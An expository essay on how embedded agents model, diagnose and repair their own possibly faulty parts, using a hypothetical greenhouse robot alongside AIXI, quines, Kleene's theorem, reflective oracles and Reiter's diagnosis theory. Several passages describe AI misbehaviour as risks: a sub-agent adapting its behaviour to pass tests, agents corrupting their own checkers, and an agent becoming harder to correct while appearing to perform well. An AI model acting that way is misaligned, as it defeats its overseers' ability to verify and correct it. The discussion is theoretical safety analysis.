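# Self-Modelling and Self-Repair in Embedded Agents Made of Fallible Components

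## What does it mean for an agent to be part of its world and made of parts that can fail?

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is any robot or program that runs on real hardware. Such an agent is made of parts such as sensors, a memory, a planner, a record of its goals and the machinery it reasons with. Any of these can break, become corrupted or be badly designed from the start. An agent that can inspect and change its own parts can in principle repair them, but it has to use its own parts to do so, and it may need the faulty one.

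Researchers in logic and in agent foundations (the mathematical study of ideal reasoners) ask when an agent can trust its own reasoning, or that of an improved version of itself. They mostly assume that the parts doing the reasoning work correctly. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers expect parts to fail, but usually assume that someone else has decided what the machine is for. Few works cover agents whose purpose is stored in one of the parts that may fail.

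### Outside the world and inside it

Most theories of rational choice describe an agent that stands outside its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to contrast this kind of agent with one that is part of its environment. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can affect it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and her decisions are events in that world.

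Demski and Garrabrant list four traits of an agent like Emmy. She has no clearly defined channels for input and output, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and her parts resemble the things around her. These traits are related, since she can improve herself only because she has parts to change. In the standard account of learning, a reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and eliminates those that its observations contradict. This account doesn't fit Emmy because she is too small to store even one world in full detail, so the true one is not on her list. The similarity between her parts and her surroundings matters most for repair, because heat, damp and radiation act on her memory as they do on a fence post.

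### AIXI

Alexei has an exact mathematical counterpart in AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. A program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. At each step AIXI drops the programs that fail to reproduce what it has observed, calculates the reward the remaining programs predict for each course of action, and takes the action with the highest weighted total.

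No computer can run this procedure. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it is a different kind of object from anything it reasons about. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also criticizes AIXI for defining rationality only by constructing an agent far bigger than the world it has to learn about.

Researchers have long assumed that AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, but their result is narrower than the common belief. They begin with the original AIXI model's assumption that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. The most direct remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its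 observations, treating both as products of the same laws. They call this agent joint AIXI.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action just taken. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the observed rewards tends to zero, whereas the probability ordinary AIXI assigns never falls below some fixed positive value. No program can compute this sequence, and the proof assumes an adversary chooses it. Wyeth and Hutter allow the adversary because joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its hypothesis class, so it is hard to guarantee anything about them. It is an open question whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence when choosing its own actions.

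Joint AIXI's probabilities for the possible next symbols can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to exactly one also removes part of the problem, since the agent then learns every deterministic environment, with or without an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance. They prefer a variant that uses reflective oracles, which let an agent reason about others as powerful as itself, but it too assumes unlimited computation, and they leave open how it would treat self-improvement.

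*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further in the same direction. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, including the agent itself and how it learns, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. The paper focuses mainly on cooperation, where an agent that is unsure what it will do can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

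None of this work is about damage. Joint AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues may be uncertain about themselves, but they calculate without errors, which is not guaranteed for an agent built from real parts.

### A robot in a greenhouse

A robot that tends a greenhouse might have seven parts. A temperature sensor measures the air. A memory keeps the readings and a log of what the robot did. A world-model predicts what will happen if the robot opens a vent or turns on the heater, and a planner uses those predictions to choose an action. A goal record stores what the robot is meant to achieve, such as a good crop of tomatoes. An editor can rewrite the other parts, and a checker decides whether each change the editor proposes takes effect.

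The robot is hypothetical, but it is close to what current research describes. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a feedback loop in which the outcomes of a robot's tasks are used to train its model and to revise the software around the model and even the design of the robot's body.

A fault is a state or design of a part that makes it do something other than what it is for. Engineers distinguish a fault from its consequences. In the vocabulary of *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which is still in use, a fault causes an error, which is a wrong value somewhere in the system's state, and an error that reaches outside the system causes a failure. If the robot's sensor has drifted, the drift is the fault, the "19 degrees" in memory on a 24-degree afternoon is the error, and the wilted seedlings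 are the failure. An error doesn't always cause a failure, because a wrong number that no part reads does no harm.

Avizienis and colleagues sort faults by eight criteria and identify 31 likely combinations. For an agent that has to repair itself, four broad kinds matter because they need different remedies.

A neutron from a cosmic ray can flip a bit in the robot's memory without damaging the chip. Writing the correct value back fully fixes the error, provided the robot still has that value somewhere.

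Lasting breakage is different, since a worn-out memory cell will spoil the new value too. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) gives the usual rule that only new hardware corrects a permanent fault, and adds that intermittent faults are often early signs of one. It is therefore hard to tell from a single incident whether a fault is temporary or permanent. Operators of large data centres report that roughly one chip in a thousand has a defect that makes it produce wrong results with no warning. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) tested more than 3,000 suspect or defective servers from Google's fleet. Their tool executes an instruction twice in a row and compares the results, and it caught 39% more defective machines than checks on the final output of the same programs. It works because a broken circuit often produces different results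 for the same calculation, depending on what the processor was doing just before. Only one of the defective servers they analysed produced its errors in a test of a single instruction, so a robot's part can be permanently broken and still pass nearly every short test the robot gives it.

Copying a design also copies its errors. Vavelidou and colleagues note that a design bug affects most or all of the chips in a batch, so fitting an identical spare doesn't remove the bug. Software has the same problem. If the programmer of the world-model forgot that open vents let in moths, every backup copy omits the moths too. The description of what the system should do can also be wrong. Avizienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a machine meets its written specification but the specification misdescribes the machine's purpose, and they add that people may recognise such a failure only by its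 consequences. In an agent, this kind of fault would most obviously occur in the goal record.

Finally, a part may pursue a goal of its own. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that creates a sub-agent to make money as a step towards some larger goal. The sub-agent proposes plans that look merely profitable but would wreck everything else. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because a search over a large enough space of programs can find one with its own goal. Unlike a cracked sensor, such a part has a reason to adapt its behaviour to pass tests.

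### The sensor and the checker

Suppose the greenhouse sensor starts to read five degrees low. The heater runs too long and the plants droop. To suspect the sensor, the robot needs a self-model, a representation of its own parts, how they work and how they may fail. It can then notice that the heater's power use no longer matches the readings, and plan to test the sensor in melting ice, where it should read zero. The sensor reads minus five. The editor proposes adding five degrees to every reading, and the checker compares the corrected readings with the ice bath and approves the change. The robot has now carried out a self-repair, which means that an agent restores or replaces a faulty part through its own action.

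This case is easy because the robot can judge the sensor without relying on it. It is not trivial, since the robot's memory now holds weeks of bad readings and its world-model may have learnt from them. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot starts with a 10% probability that the sensor has drifted, and that a drifted sensor fails the ice test 95% of the time and a sound one 5% of the time. One failed test raises the probability of drift to about 68%, and a second, independent failure raises it to about 98%.

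The fault could instead be in the checker. Its programmer may have had it test every change only against records of daytime conditions, so it approves changes that kill the plants at night. When the editor drafts a correction to the checker, the faulty checker has to approve it. On daytime records, the new checker does no better than the old one and takes longer to run, so the old one rejects it. Meanwhile, the old checker keeps approving bad changes to the planner and the world-model, which introduces more faults. A self-test does not help much, because if a checker with this fault is as likely to pass as a sound one, passing gives the robot no evidence that its checker is sound.

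In engineering, Avizienis and colleagues observe that a mechanism for detecting failures can itself go wrong, by raising a false alarm or missing a real failure, and that such mechanisms also need protection; they mention "self-checking checkers". A second checker improves the odds if it fails for different reasons from the first, but it adds another part that can be faulty.

Present-day systems already face a mild form of the problem. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent proposes small changes to its own neural network overnight and tests them. One night its quick, small tests showed that an edit increased the number of tasks completed, but a slower run on held-out tasks did not confirm the gain. Without this second check, which requires one more run on 256 tasks each night, the edit would have been adopted. The instructions in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement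 for Coding Agents* (2026) allow agents to rewrite their own code but forbid them to modify the tests or the evaluation software. This rule prevents an agent from corrupting its checker, but also from repairing it.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) gives a reason to care more about the checker than about a visible drop in performance. An agent that can change what it is able to represent, how it learns or which edits it accepts may keep doing its tasks well while becoming harder to correct. In the greenhouse, the tomatoes could look fine for a whole season after the checker had stopped working properly.

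### Successors, stability and two demands

Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own parts, including repair. The agent that exists afterwards is called the successor. A new agent that the first one builds is also called a successor, because both cases raise the question of why the first agent should expect the second to do what the first wants.

An agent is reflectively stable if it does not prefer to change its own design after examining it. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky applies the term to individual features, calling a feature stable when an agent that has it will only make successors that have it too. His example of an unstable feature is satisficing, which means accepting any plan whose expected score clears some threshold. A satisficer would approve a successor that also satisfices, but it might also approve one that maximises the score, since that clears the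 threshold too. Wanting only paperclips is stable, because an agent with that desire would only build others that share it.

Stability is therefore not good in itself. One flipped bit in the greenhouse robot's goal record can change the target temperature from 22 degrees to 54. If the planner and the checker evaluate every proposal against that record, they will score a return to 22 as worse, so the fault will persist.

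To keep itself in order over a long time, an agent must represent each of its parts as possibly faulty and be able to revise any of them. Demski asks for something close to this in *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda on how a machine could learn correct behaviour when no source of instruction is fully reliable. In this agenda, any piece of feedback may be corrupt, and every part that adapts its behaviour should be open to correction, including the part that handles corrections.

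An agent can meet either demand without the other. A coding agent that has been told not to change its tests may represent quite accurately that they are poor, but it can't fix them. A robot that rewrites any part on request, but never doubts the part that judges the requests, meets the second demand and not the first. The second demand is hard to meet even though it doesn't require an agent to revise everything at once, which would leave nothing to do the revising. The greenhouse robot has at least one part it can't revise, because its editor rewrites only the other parts. The first demand is complicated by the fact that the robot's self-model can also be wrong, so the robot has to represent the possible faults of that model too.

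## Can an agent contain a complete description of itself?

A robot that repairs itself from a description of its own parts seems to need an infinitely long description. The description is stored in the robot's memory, so a complete version would have to include a description of itself, then a description of that description, and so on. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, state the problem for text, where no finite string of symbols can contain an exact copy of itself plus anything else, because the copy would already be as long as the whole.

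The solution is to store a description of everything except the description, along with machinery that can work out the missing piece.

### Quines

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without being given it. The trick also works in English:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotes: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotes:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes down exactly the text above. The quoted half contains only the instruction, not itself. The reader produces the full text by using the same words twice, once as plain text and once as a quotation.

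In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The first command stores a template under the name `c`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap for quoted text, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second command fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is `c = `, then the template in quotation marks, then `; print(c % c)`. Together, these are the original line.

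Zhang and colleagues point out that every new function in a self-describing program has to appear twice, once in the working code and once in the description. This overhead is much smaller for a very regular structure. *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) uses the same technique to design square tiles that group into large blocks, each of which behaves like a single tile of the same set. In a block N tiles wide, the number of steps needed to check the self-description grows only as a power of log N, so a large block has plenty of room for the computation.

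### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene had proved the general result in 1938. Take any program p that has two inputs, a piece of code and some data. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program p* which, for all data d, does what p would do if it received p*'s own code:

p*(d) = p(p*, d)

The proof works like the quine. For any two-input program u, let S(u) be the program that takes data d and runs u on the pair (u, d), so that u receives its own code. Now choose a particular u, the program that takes a pair (x, d), constructs S(x), and runs p on (S(x), d). Let p* be S(u). Then

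p*(d) = u(u, d) = p(S(u), d) = p(p*, d).

*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) derives Hartley Rogers's version of the recursion theorem from Kleene's. In Rogers's version, every computable transformation of programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

The theorem lets a programmer write a program as if it had access to its own full text. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives the example of a program that recognises its own code when given it as input. A self-repairing agent could use such a program to test whether a backup is a copy of itself.

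The theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting program does anything useful, or even that it finishes. For example, suppose a transformation turns each program into one that runs it and adds one to the answer. By the theorem, some program must behave like its transformed version. Since no number equals itself plus one, that program must never produce an answer.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

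In the late 1940s, John von Neumann faced the same regress in physical form. Machines usually build things simpler than themselves, but living things have offspring as complex as they are. Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among many spare parts and asked how it could assemble a copy of itself.

Zhang and colleagues describe von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which has three working parts and a tape. A constructor builds whatever machine a tape describes, a copier duplicates a tape without interpreting it, and a controller runs the other two in the right order. The machine's own tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not the tape. To reproduce the machine, the controller first has the copier duplicate the tape. It then has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, attaches the other copy to it, and releases it. The offspring has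 everything the parent had, including a tape, so it can reproduce too.

The constructor follows the instructions on the tape, and the copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, just as the quine uses its template both as instructions and as text to quote. A designer can also add a fourth part to the machine and describe that part on the tape, and all the offspring will inherit it.

Von Neumann believed such machines had a critical size. Machines below it would produce simpler offspring, while machines above it could produce offspring as complex as themselves or more so. He never defined this size exactly. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation well enough to guide changes to itself.

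### The limits of self-prediction

An agent that has its own code may still be unable to tell what it will do. Suppose the greenhouse robot has a predictor that reads a program's code and forecasts whether the program will open the vent. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a programmer can write a program that gives its own code to this predictor and then does the opposite of the forecast. Any forecast the predictor makes about this program will be wrong, however good the predictor is, so it can avoid error only by never answering.

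This limit applies only to agents that react against their forecasts. If the robot opens the vent whenever the air is above 26 degrees, a predictor can forecast its behaviour perfectly from the temperature. If an agent instead always does what its predictor forecasts, every forecast comes true, so accuracy is no evidence that the predictor is working properly.

The robot also can't run fast enough to fully simulate a decision while making it. Suppose the robot takes N steps to reach a decision, and these steps include a full simulation of the same N steps. Simulating a step takes at least one step, and the robot needs at least one more to use the result. N would then have to be at least N + 1, which is impossible. A faster chip doesn't help, because a full simulation has to include the faster chip. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes the game theorist Ken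 Binmore on the related point that a universal computer can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

The robot can still run a partial simulation of itself by simulating only some of its parts, using a rough model of the whole, or stopping after a fixed number of steps. Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program that simulates the first T steps of its own run. The textbook author Nigel Cutland named this kind of program "introspection".

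### Reflective oracles

The contrarian program defeats any predictor that has to give a definite forecast. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by allowing the predictor to answer at random sometimes. Their predictor is a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot, and a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

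Let the output 1 mean that the robot opens the vent. A contrarian robot asks the oracle whether its own probability of opening the vent is greater than 1/2. It opens the vent if the answer is no and doesn't if the answer is yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the robot opens the vent with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then q = 1 and the robot never opens the vent, which is a contradiction.
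- If 1 − q is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then q = 0 and the robot always opens the vent, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and q = 1/2 is consistent.

The oracle therefore has to toss a fair coin. If the robot asked about a threshold of 0.7 instead, q would be 0.3, and the robot would open the vent 70% of the time.

An agent can also use the oracle to make decisions without simulating itself. Suppose opening the vent has an expected value of 0.8 and keeping it shut has an expected value of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks the oracle whether a helper program, which outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.65, is more likely than not to output 1. The oracle answers yes, so the agent opens the vent. If the two values were equal, the helper's probability would be 1/2 and either answer would lead to a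 best action. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this method always selects a best action, even when the agent's environment contains other agents that use the same oracle.

They also prove that reflective oracles exist, but their proof gives no way to build one. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues show that a program can approximate some reflective oracles. The program's estimates converge to the right probabilities, but it cannot compute how close they are.

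Programs that never finish cause another difficulty. The oracle has to assign their missing probability arbitrarily to some output. Meulemans and colleagues propose an oracle that only answers questions about its own predictions of what comes next. This removes the arbitrary choice, but agents that use it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

All these results require the oracle to answer correctly whenever the probability is not exactly at the threshold. They resolve the paradox of self-prediction but not the problem of a predictor that breaks, and in the greenhouse the oracle could fail like any other part.

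### Self-AIXI

AIXI, the idealised agent from the previous section, plans by searching all its possible future actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines a variant, Self-AIXI, that predicts its own future actions instead. It starts with a probability for each of many policies it might be following and updates these probabilities as it observes its own actions.

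Suppose the robot considers two policies equally likely. One opens the vent 90% of the time in the current conditions, and the other 30% of the time. If the robot then opens the vent, the probability of the first policy rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

Self-AIXI estimates the total reward it would get from taking each available action and then behaving as it predicts it will. It chooses the action with the highest estimate, so each choice is at least as good as its predicted behaviour. It then uses that choice to update its predictions of its own behaviour. Over time, these small improvements can replace a long search. In tests of simplified versions, Self-AIXI beat AIXI in three environments and matched it in the other two.

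Catt and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. The agent's real policy must be among those it considers, and a technical condition must limit how much worse the agent can do after actions it would not normally take. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a set of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own, but note that nobody had shown the technical condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes this condition for a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random. It proves that this version's performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible if its hypotheses include the truth.

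Self-AIXI's uncertainty about itself is still too limited for an agent that can be damaged. As Wyeth and Hutter observe, it treats its policy and its environment as independent. It can learn that it behaves strangely after humid days, because a policy may depend on past observations. But it has no hypothesis in which damp is corroding both the vent hinge and its planner, so a stiff hinge gives it no reason to doubt the planner.

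### Theorems on complete self-modification

Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that can change itself. Its text consists of a body and a description of that body. The body contains a kernel that runs the whole process, settings that specify an evaluator and a modifier, and free storage. In each round the program reconstructs its own source code from the description, simulates it for up to T steps, evaluates the result, and outputs new source code as its successor. The design is closely related to the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial.

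Their completeness theorem states that any program of this form can reach any source code in a finite number of rounds, and that every intermediate program keeps that form. In the proof, one modifier stores every possible string in turn until the desired code appears, and a second modifier then outputs that code.

The proof does not fit the definitions. Zhang and colleagues define a round as applying the program's stored evaluator and modifier, but the proof replaces these with others. A program whose stored modifier returns the source code unchanged satisfies all the stated conditions, yet its only successor is itself. More generally, every program with the required form has exactly one successor, and the process stops at the first successor without that form. A given program can therefore reach at most one text without that form, not all of them.

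A weaker claim does hold, that no region of the body is protected from change if the modifier can be chosen freely. This is close to the obvious fact that, for any given text, some program can output it. Whether a safety rule written into the source code survives depends on the particular modifier and evaluator, and on whether they run correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no such rule is guaranteed to survive, but a program that always returns itself unchanged would keep the rule for as long as its hardware worked.

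One step in their argument is useful for repair. The greenhouse robot's editor can rewrite every part except itself, and the kernel has the same limitation. They solve this by writing a new kernel into storage while the old one is still running, switching control to the new kernel, and then having it overwrite the old one. A robot could replace its editor in the same way, but the new editor has to work because it must carry out the last step itself.

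A second theorem runs in the opposite direction. It states that any finite system capable of complete self-modification must have a body, a description of that body, and an interpreter that can expand the description. It relies on two assumptions:

1. Nothing outside the system supplies it with its own source code.
2. The system computes each change itself, although it may use outside information such as a reward.

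If a system edits its own source code to produce a successor, and the edit changes nothing, the successor is identical to the original. A system that can produce this successor can therefore produce its whole source code. Since the code can't contain a literal copy of itself, the system must generate the copy from a description.

This argument assumes that a system changes itself by writing out a complete successor. An agent can also edit itself in place. When the greenhouse robot's editor changes one line of the planner, the other lines stay where they are, and an edit that changes nothing requires no action. The first assumption also excludes systems whose hardware gives them access to their own code, though many ordinary programs can read their own files. Taken literally, the definition of complete self-modification is impossible to satisfy, because it requires a system to be able to write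 anything anywhere and keep that ability afterwards, but a system that overwrites itself with blanks has no abilities left. The theorem therefore does not establish that every self-modifying agent needs a stored description of itself.

Their third theorem is better supported. It applies Rice's theorem, a standard result that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. Therefore, no evaluator can always determine whether a program performs well enough to count as an improvement. An agent can avoid this limit by judging only how a successor behaves over its first T steps, but then it may approve a change that does harm at step T + 1.

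### Damage to the body and damage to the description

So far, the description and the body have matched. A fault can change either one without changing the other, and the quine shows how different the results are. In Python, `#` makes the computer ignore the rest of the line, so a stray `#` at the end does no harm. Suppose one appears in the working code:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)#`

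This program prints the original line without the `#`. The template is intact, so the copy is free of the fault. Now suppose that the stray character appears inside the template instead:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)#'; print(c % c)`

The working code is still intact, but the program prints a version with `#` in both places, which then reproduces itself exactly. A check that compared each program with its output would detect the fault only in the first generation.

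Von Neumann's machine behaves the same way. If its extra fourth part breaks but the tape is intact, the offspring gets a working replacement. If the tape's description of that part changes, the parent works as before and all its descendants inherit the change. Damage to the tape's description of the constructor, copier or controller can leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

The program of Zhang and colleagues has a related weakness. They take it as an axiom that the kernel recovers the program's exact source code by decoding the description. If a fault has altered the body, the decoded text is the code from before the fault, so a simulation based on it will predict how a healthy version would behave. If the kernel still works, the next successor will be free of the damage, but the program will not have detected it. An agent that read its actual body instead could detect the damage, but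 it might then write the altered code into a new description and destroy the only good record.

An agent could keep both a goal record and a self-description and compare them. Suppose the greenhouse robot's goal record gives a target of 54 degrees and its self-description gives 22. A flipped bit in either record would explain the difference. The owner might also have switched to heat-treating the empty greenhouse against pests without updating the description, in which case restoring the old value would undo a legitimate change. The comparison shows that the records disagree, but not which one to correct. If the original designer had written the same wrong temperature in both places, the comparison would not reveal the error.

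## How can an agent work out which of its parts has failed?

When the greenhouse robot finds 54 degrees in its goal record and 22 in its self-description, it can tell that something is wrong but not where. To locate the fault, it needs a model of how each number got there and what could have gone wrong on the way.

### Code as evidence of what a programmer meant

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, proposed giving an AI such a model of itself and called the design "causal validity semantics". An AI built this way regards itself as the result of a chain of causes in which its programmers had intentions, worked out a design they thought would fulfil them, and typed in the code. Any of these steps can go wrong, so a line of the AI's code is only evidence of what a fallible programmer thought should be there.

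Yudkowsky calls anything that disrupts the chain an "extraneous cause". Suppose an AI wants to type "friendly" and finds that it has typed "frq". It should check whether q is the letter it wanted after all, and whether it has a specific reason to think "frqendly" is better. If not, it deletes the q and carries on. Yudkowsky treats a programmer's typing error, a buggy line of code and a radiation bitflip in the same way. In each case, the agent tries to restore what the plan would have produced without the interference.

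This affects what the robot does about the 54 in its goal record. If it only scores proposals against the record, it will resist changing the 54. With causal validity semantics, it looks for the cause of the number and gives the number only as much authority as that cause has, which is none if the cause was a cosmic ray.

An agent that treats its goals as guesses about what its programmers want can correct a wrong goal, but Yudkowsky points out that it may still be unable to represent a mistake in how it handles goals. His design therefore treats the agent's whole architecture, including its causal validity semantics, as open to correction.

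*SIAI critique*, a reply to the guidelines from Yudkowsky's institute, objects that reasoning has to be grounded in learning from experience. Its example is the requirement that an AI model the process that created it. Yudkowsky's own training scheme partly answers this objection because it begins with simple experiences. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling. From many such corrections, the AI can learn to distinguish what the programmer meant from what arrived through the keyboard. Later lessons cover factual mistakes and then mistakes in the programmer's moral reasoning.

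A harder case is the hypothesis that the programmers are wrong about nearly everything that matters. Nothing they say can make it less likely, because their assurances that they are right come from the same source as the rest of their statements. Yudkowsky answers that the AI also got the idea that it has a purpose from them. If it distrusts the programmers, it must also distrust any rival purpose it might derive from what they gave it, and it would have to explain where a better one could come from.

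The principle that nothing is more valid than its cause also has no natural starting point, because every chain of causes leads back to something like a self-copying chemical, which has no purpose to pass on. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and instead proposes that the agent's principles jointly judge each principle and the agent's own history, a conclusion he calls very tentative. This process needs most of the principles to be intact. If a fault deleted all of them, a stored record of what the programmers had done would not restore them.

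A year later, in *Re*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) was still tentatively confident, writing that any flaw he could imagine should look wrong to the AI, given its model of him as a fallible programmer. But in an imaginary conversation in the same message, the AI raises the serious objection that if its foundations are wrong, they will lead it to think it is right. It says it can help to design safeguards in advance, but can't be sure of recognising the error when the time comes.

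The programmer in the conversation replies that the AI should lean towards deferring. Going along with mistaken programmers is probably a recoverable error, while refusing programmers who are right may not be. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent with a similar attitude, which thinks its design may contain errors and welcomes outside correction. This is a good reason to ask for help, but it doesn't identify the faulty part.

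### Model-based diagnosis

Engineers have a more definite procedure. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts from a description of what each part does when it is healthy. Each part has a marker, AB for "abnormal", which is true if the part is faulty. For example, an AND gate that is not abnormal outputs 1 exactly when both its inputs are 1. The description doesn't have to cover what a faulty gate does.

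The agent next assumes that every part is healthy and compares the resulting predictions with what happened. If they contradict each other, at least one part must be faulty. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts such that the contradiction disappears if those parts are faulty and all the others are healthy. "Minimal" means that no part can be left out of the set, though another diagnosis may contain fewer parts.

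Reiter's example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits:

- X1 and X2 are exclusive-or gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. X1 takes the first two digits. X2 takes X1's output and the third digit, and produces the sum digit.
- A1 and A2 are AND gates. A1 takes the first two digits, and A2 takes X1's output and the third digit.
- O1 is an OR gate that takes the outputs of A1 and A2 and produces the carry digit.

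With inputs 1, 0 and 1, the total is two, or 10 in binary, so the sum digit should be 0 and the carry digit 1. The actual circuit instead outputs a sum digit of 1 and a carry digit of 0.

The wrong sum digit shows that X1 and X2 can't both be healthy. The wrong carry digit shows that X1, A2 and O1 can't all be healthy. Reiter calls such a group a conflict set, and proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one member of every conflict set. This circuit has three diagnoses: X1 alone, X2 with A2, and X2 with O1.

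With conflict sets, a program doesn't have to test every combination of healthy and faulty parts. Five gates have 32 such combinations, and fifty have more than a thousand trillion.

This method can give a wrong diagnosis if the self-model is inaccurate. Suppose the owner of the greenhouse installs a second heater and doesn't update the robot's self-model. The air is now warmer than the one heater in the self-model could make it, and the robot may conclude that its healthy sensor is faulty. Sometimes no combination of faults would make the self-model consistent with the observations. The method then finds no diagnosis, but the robot at least has reason to suspect its self-model.

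Reiter's definition doesn't rank the three diagnoses. Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams added probabilities in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987). If each gate fails independently 1% of the time, a fault in X1 alone is about a hundred times as likely as a fault in both members of either pair. Their program also chooses the next measurement by estimating which one will leave the least uncertainty. In the adder, the best wire to measure is X1's output, which carries a 1 if X1 works and a 0 if X1 alone has failed.

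### A sensor that reads 60 °C

Probabilities matter even when there are only two explanations. Suppose the greenhouse robot's sensor reads 60 °C. Either the sensor is faulty or the greenhouse really is overheating. Assume for illustration that:

- the sensor is faulty 1% of the time, and a faulty sensor gives a reading like this one time in ten;
- the greenhouse really overheats like this 0.1% of the time, and a healthy sensor then reads correctly.

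The probability that the sensor is faulty and reads 60 is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The probability of real overheating with a healthy sensor is 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.001, so the odds are about even. A robot that considered only how often each problem occurs would favour a sensor fault by ten to one, because it would ignore that most sensor faults produce other readings.

Reading the sensor again won't show whether it is stuck at 60 or the greenhouse is overheated, because the second reading will be high in both cases. The robot needs evidence from another part.

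Suppose the motor that opens the vent has its own thermometer, which reads high in 90% of cases of real overheating and 1% of other cases. If it reads normal, the probability that the main sensor is faulty rises from about 50% to about 91%. If it reads high, the probability of real overheating rises to about 99%. These figures assume this thermometer and the main sensor fail independently. If a failing power supply disturbed both, their agreement would be much weaker evidence of overheating.

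The robot can act before it finishes its diagnosis. Opening the vent does little harm if the sensor is wrong and may save the crop if it is right. On a cold day, opening the vent also tests the sensor, because the air will cool quickly. If the reading stays at exactly 60, the sensor is probably stuck.

This conclusion assumes that the vent opened. If the hinge has jammed, the air stays hot and the robot will wrongly conclude that a sensor has failed. Every test relies on some other part, which may be the faulty one.

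### When the testers may be faulty too

In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966 report, published as a journal article in 1967), Preparata, Metze and Chien worked out when a system of n units that test one another can diagnose itself. Each test returns either pass or fail. They assumed that a healthy tester always gives the correct result, but a faulty tester may give either result, whatever the state of the unit it tests. Later work on large networks of processors, such as Ahlswede and Aydinian's *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks*, uses the same model.

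Suppose at most t units are faulty. Preparata and colleagues prove that the results can identify every faulty unit, whatever the faulty testers do, only if two conditions hold:

1. There are at least 2t + 1 units.
2. At least t other units test each unit.

Two units are not enough to find even one fault. Suppose units A and B test each other and both tests give "fail". If A is faulty, B has correctly failed A, and A's result is unreliable. If B is faulty, the reverse is true. The results don't show which unit is faulty.

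The same argument works for any system with 2t units. If the units are divided into two halves, and every unit passes the members of its own half and fails the members of the other, then either half could be the faulty one.

With three units, a ring of tests is enough. A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A. If at most one unit is faulty, the possible results are:

| Faulty unit | A tests B | B tests C | C tests A |
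|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| A | either | pass | fail |
| B | fail | either | pass |
| C | pass | fail | either |

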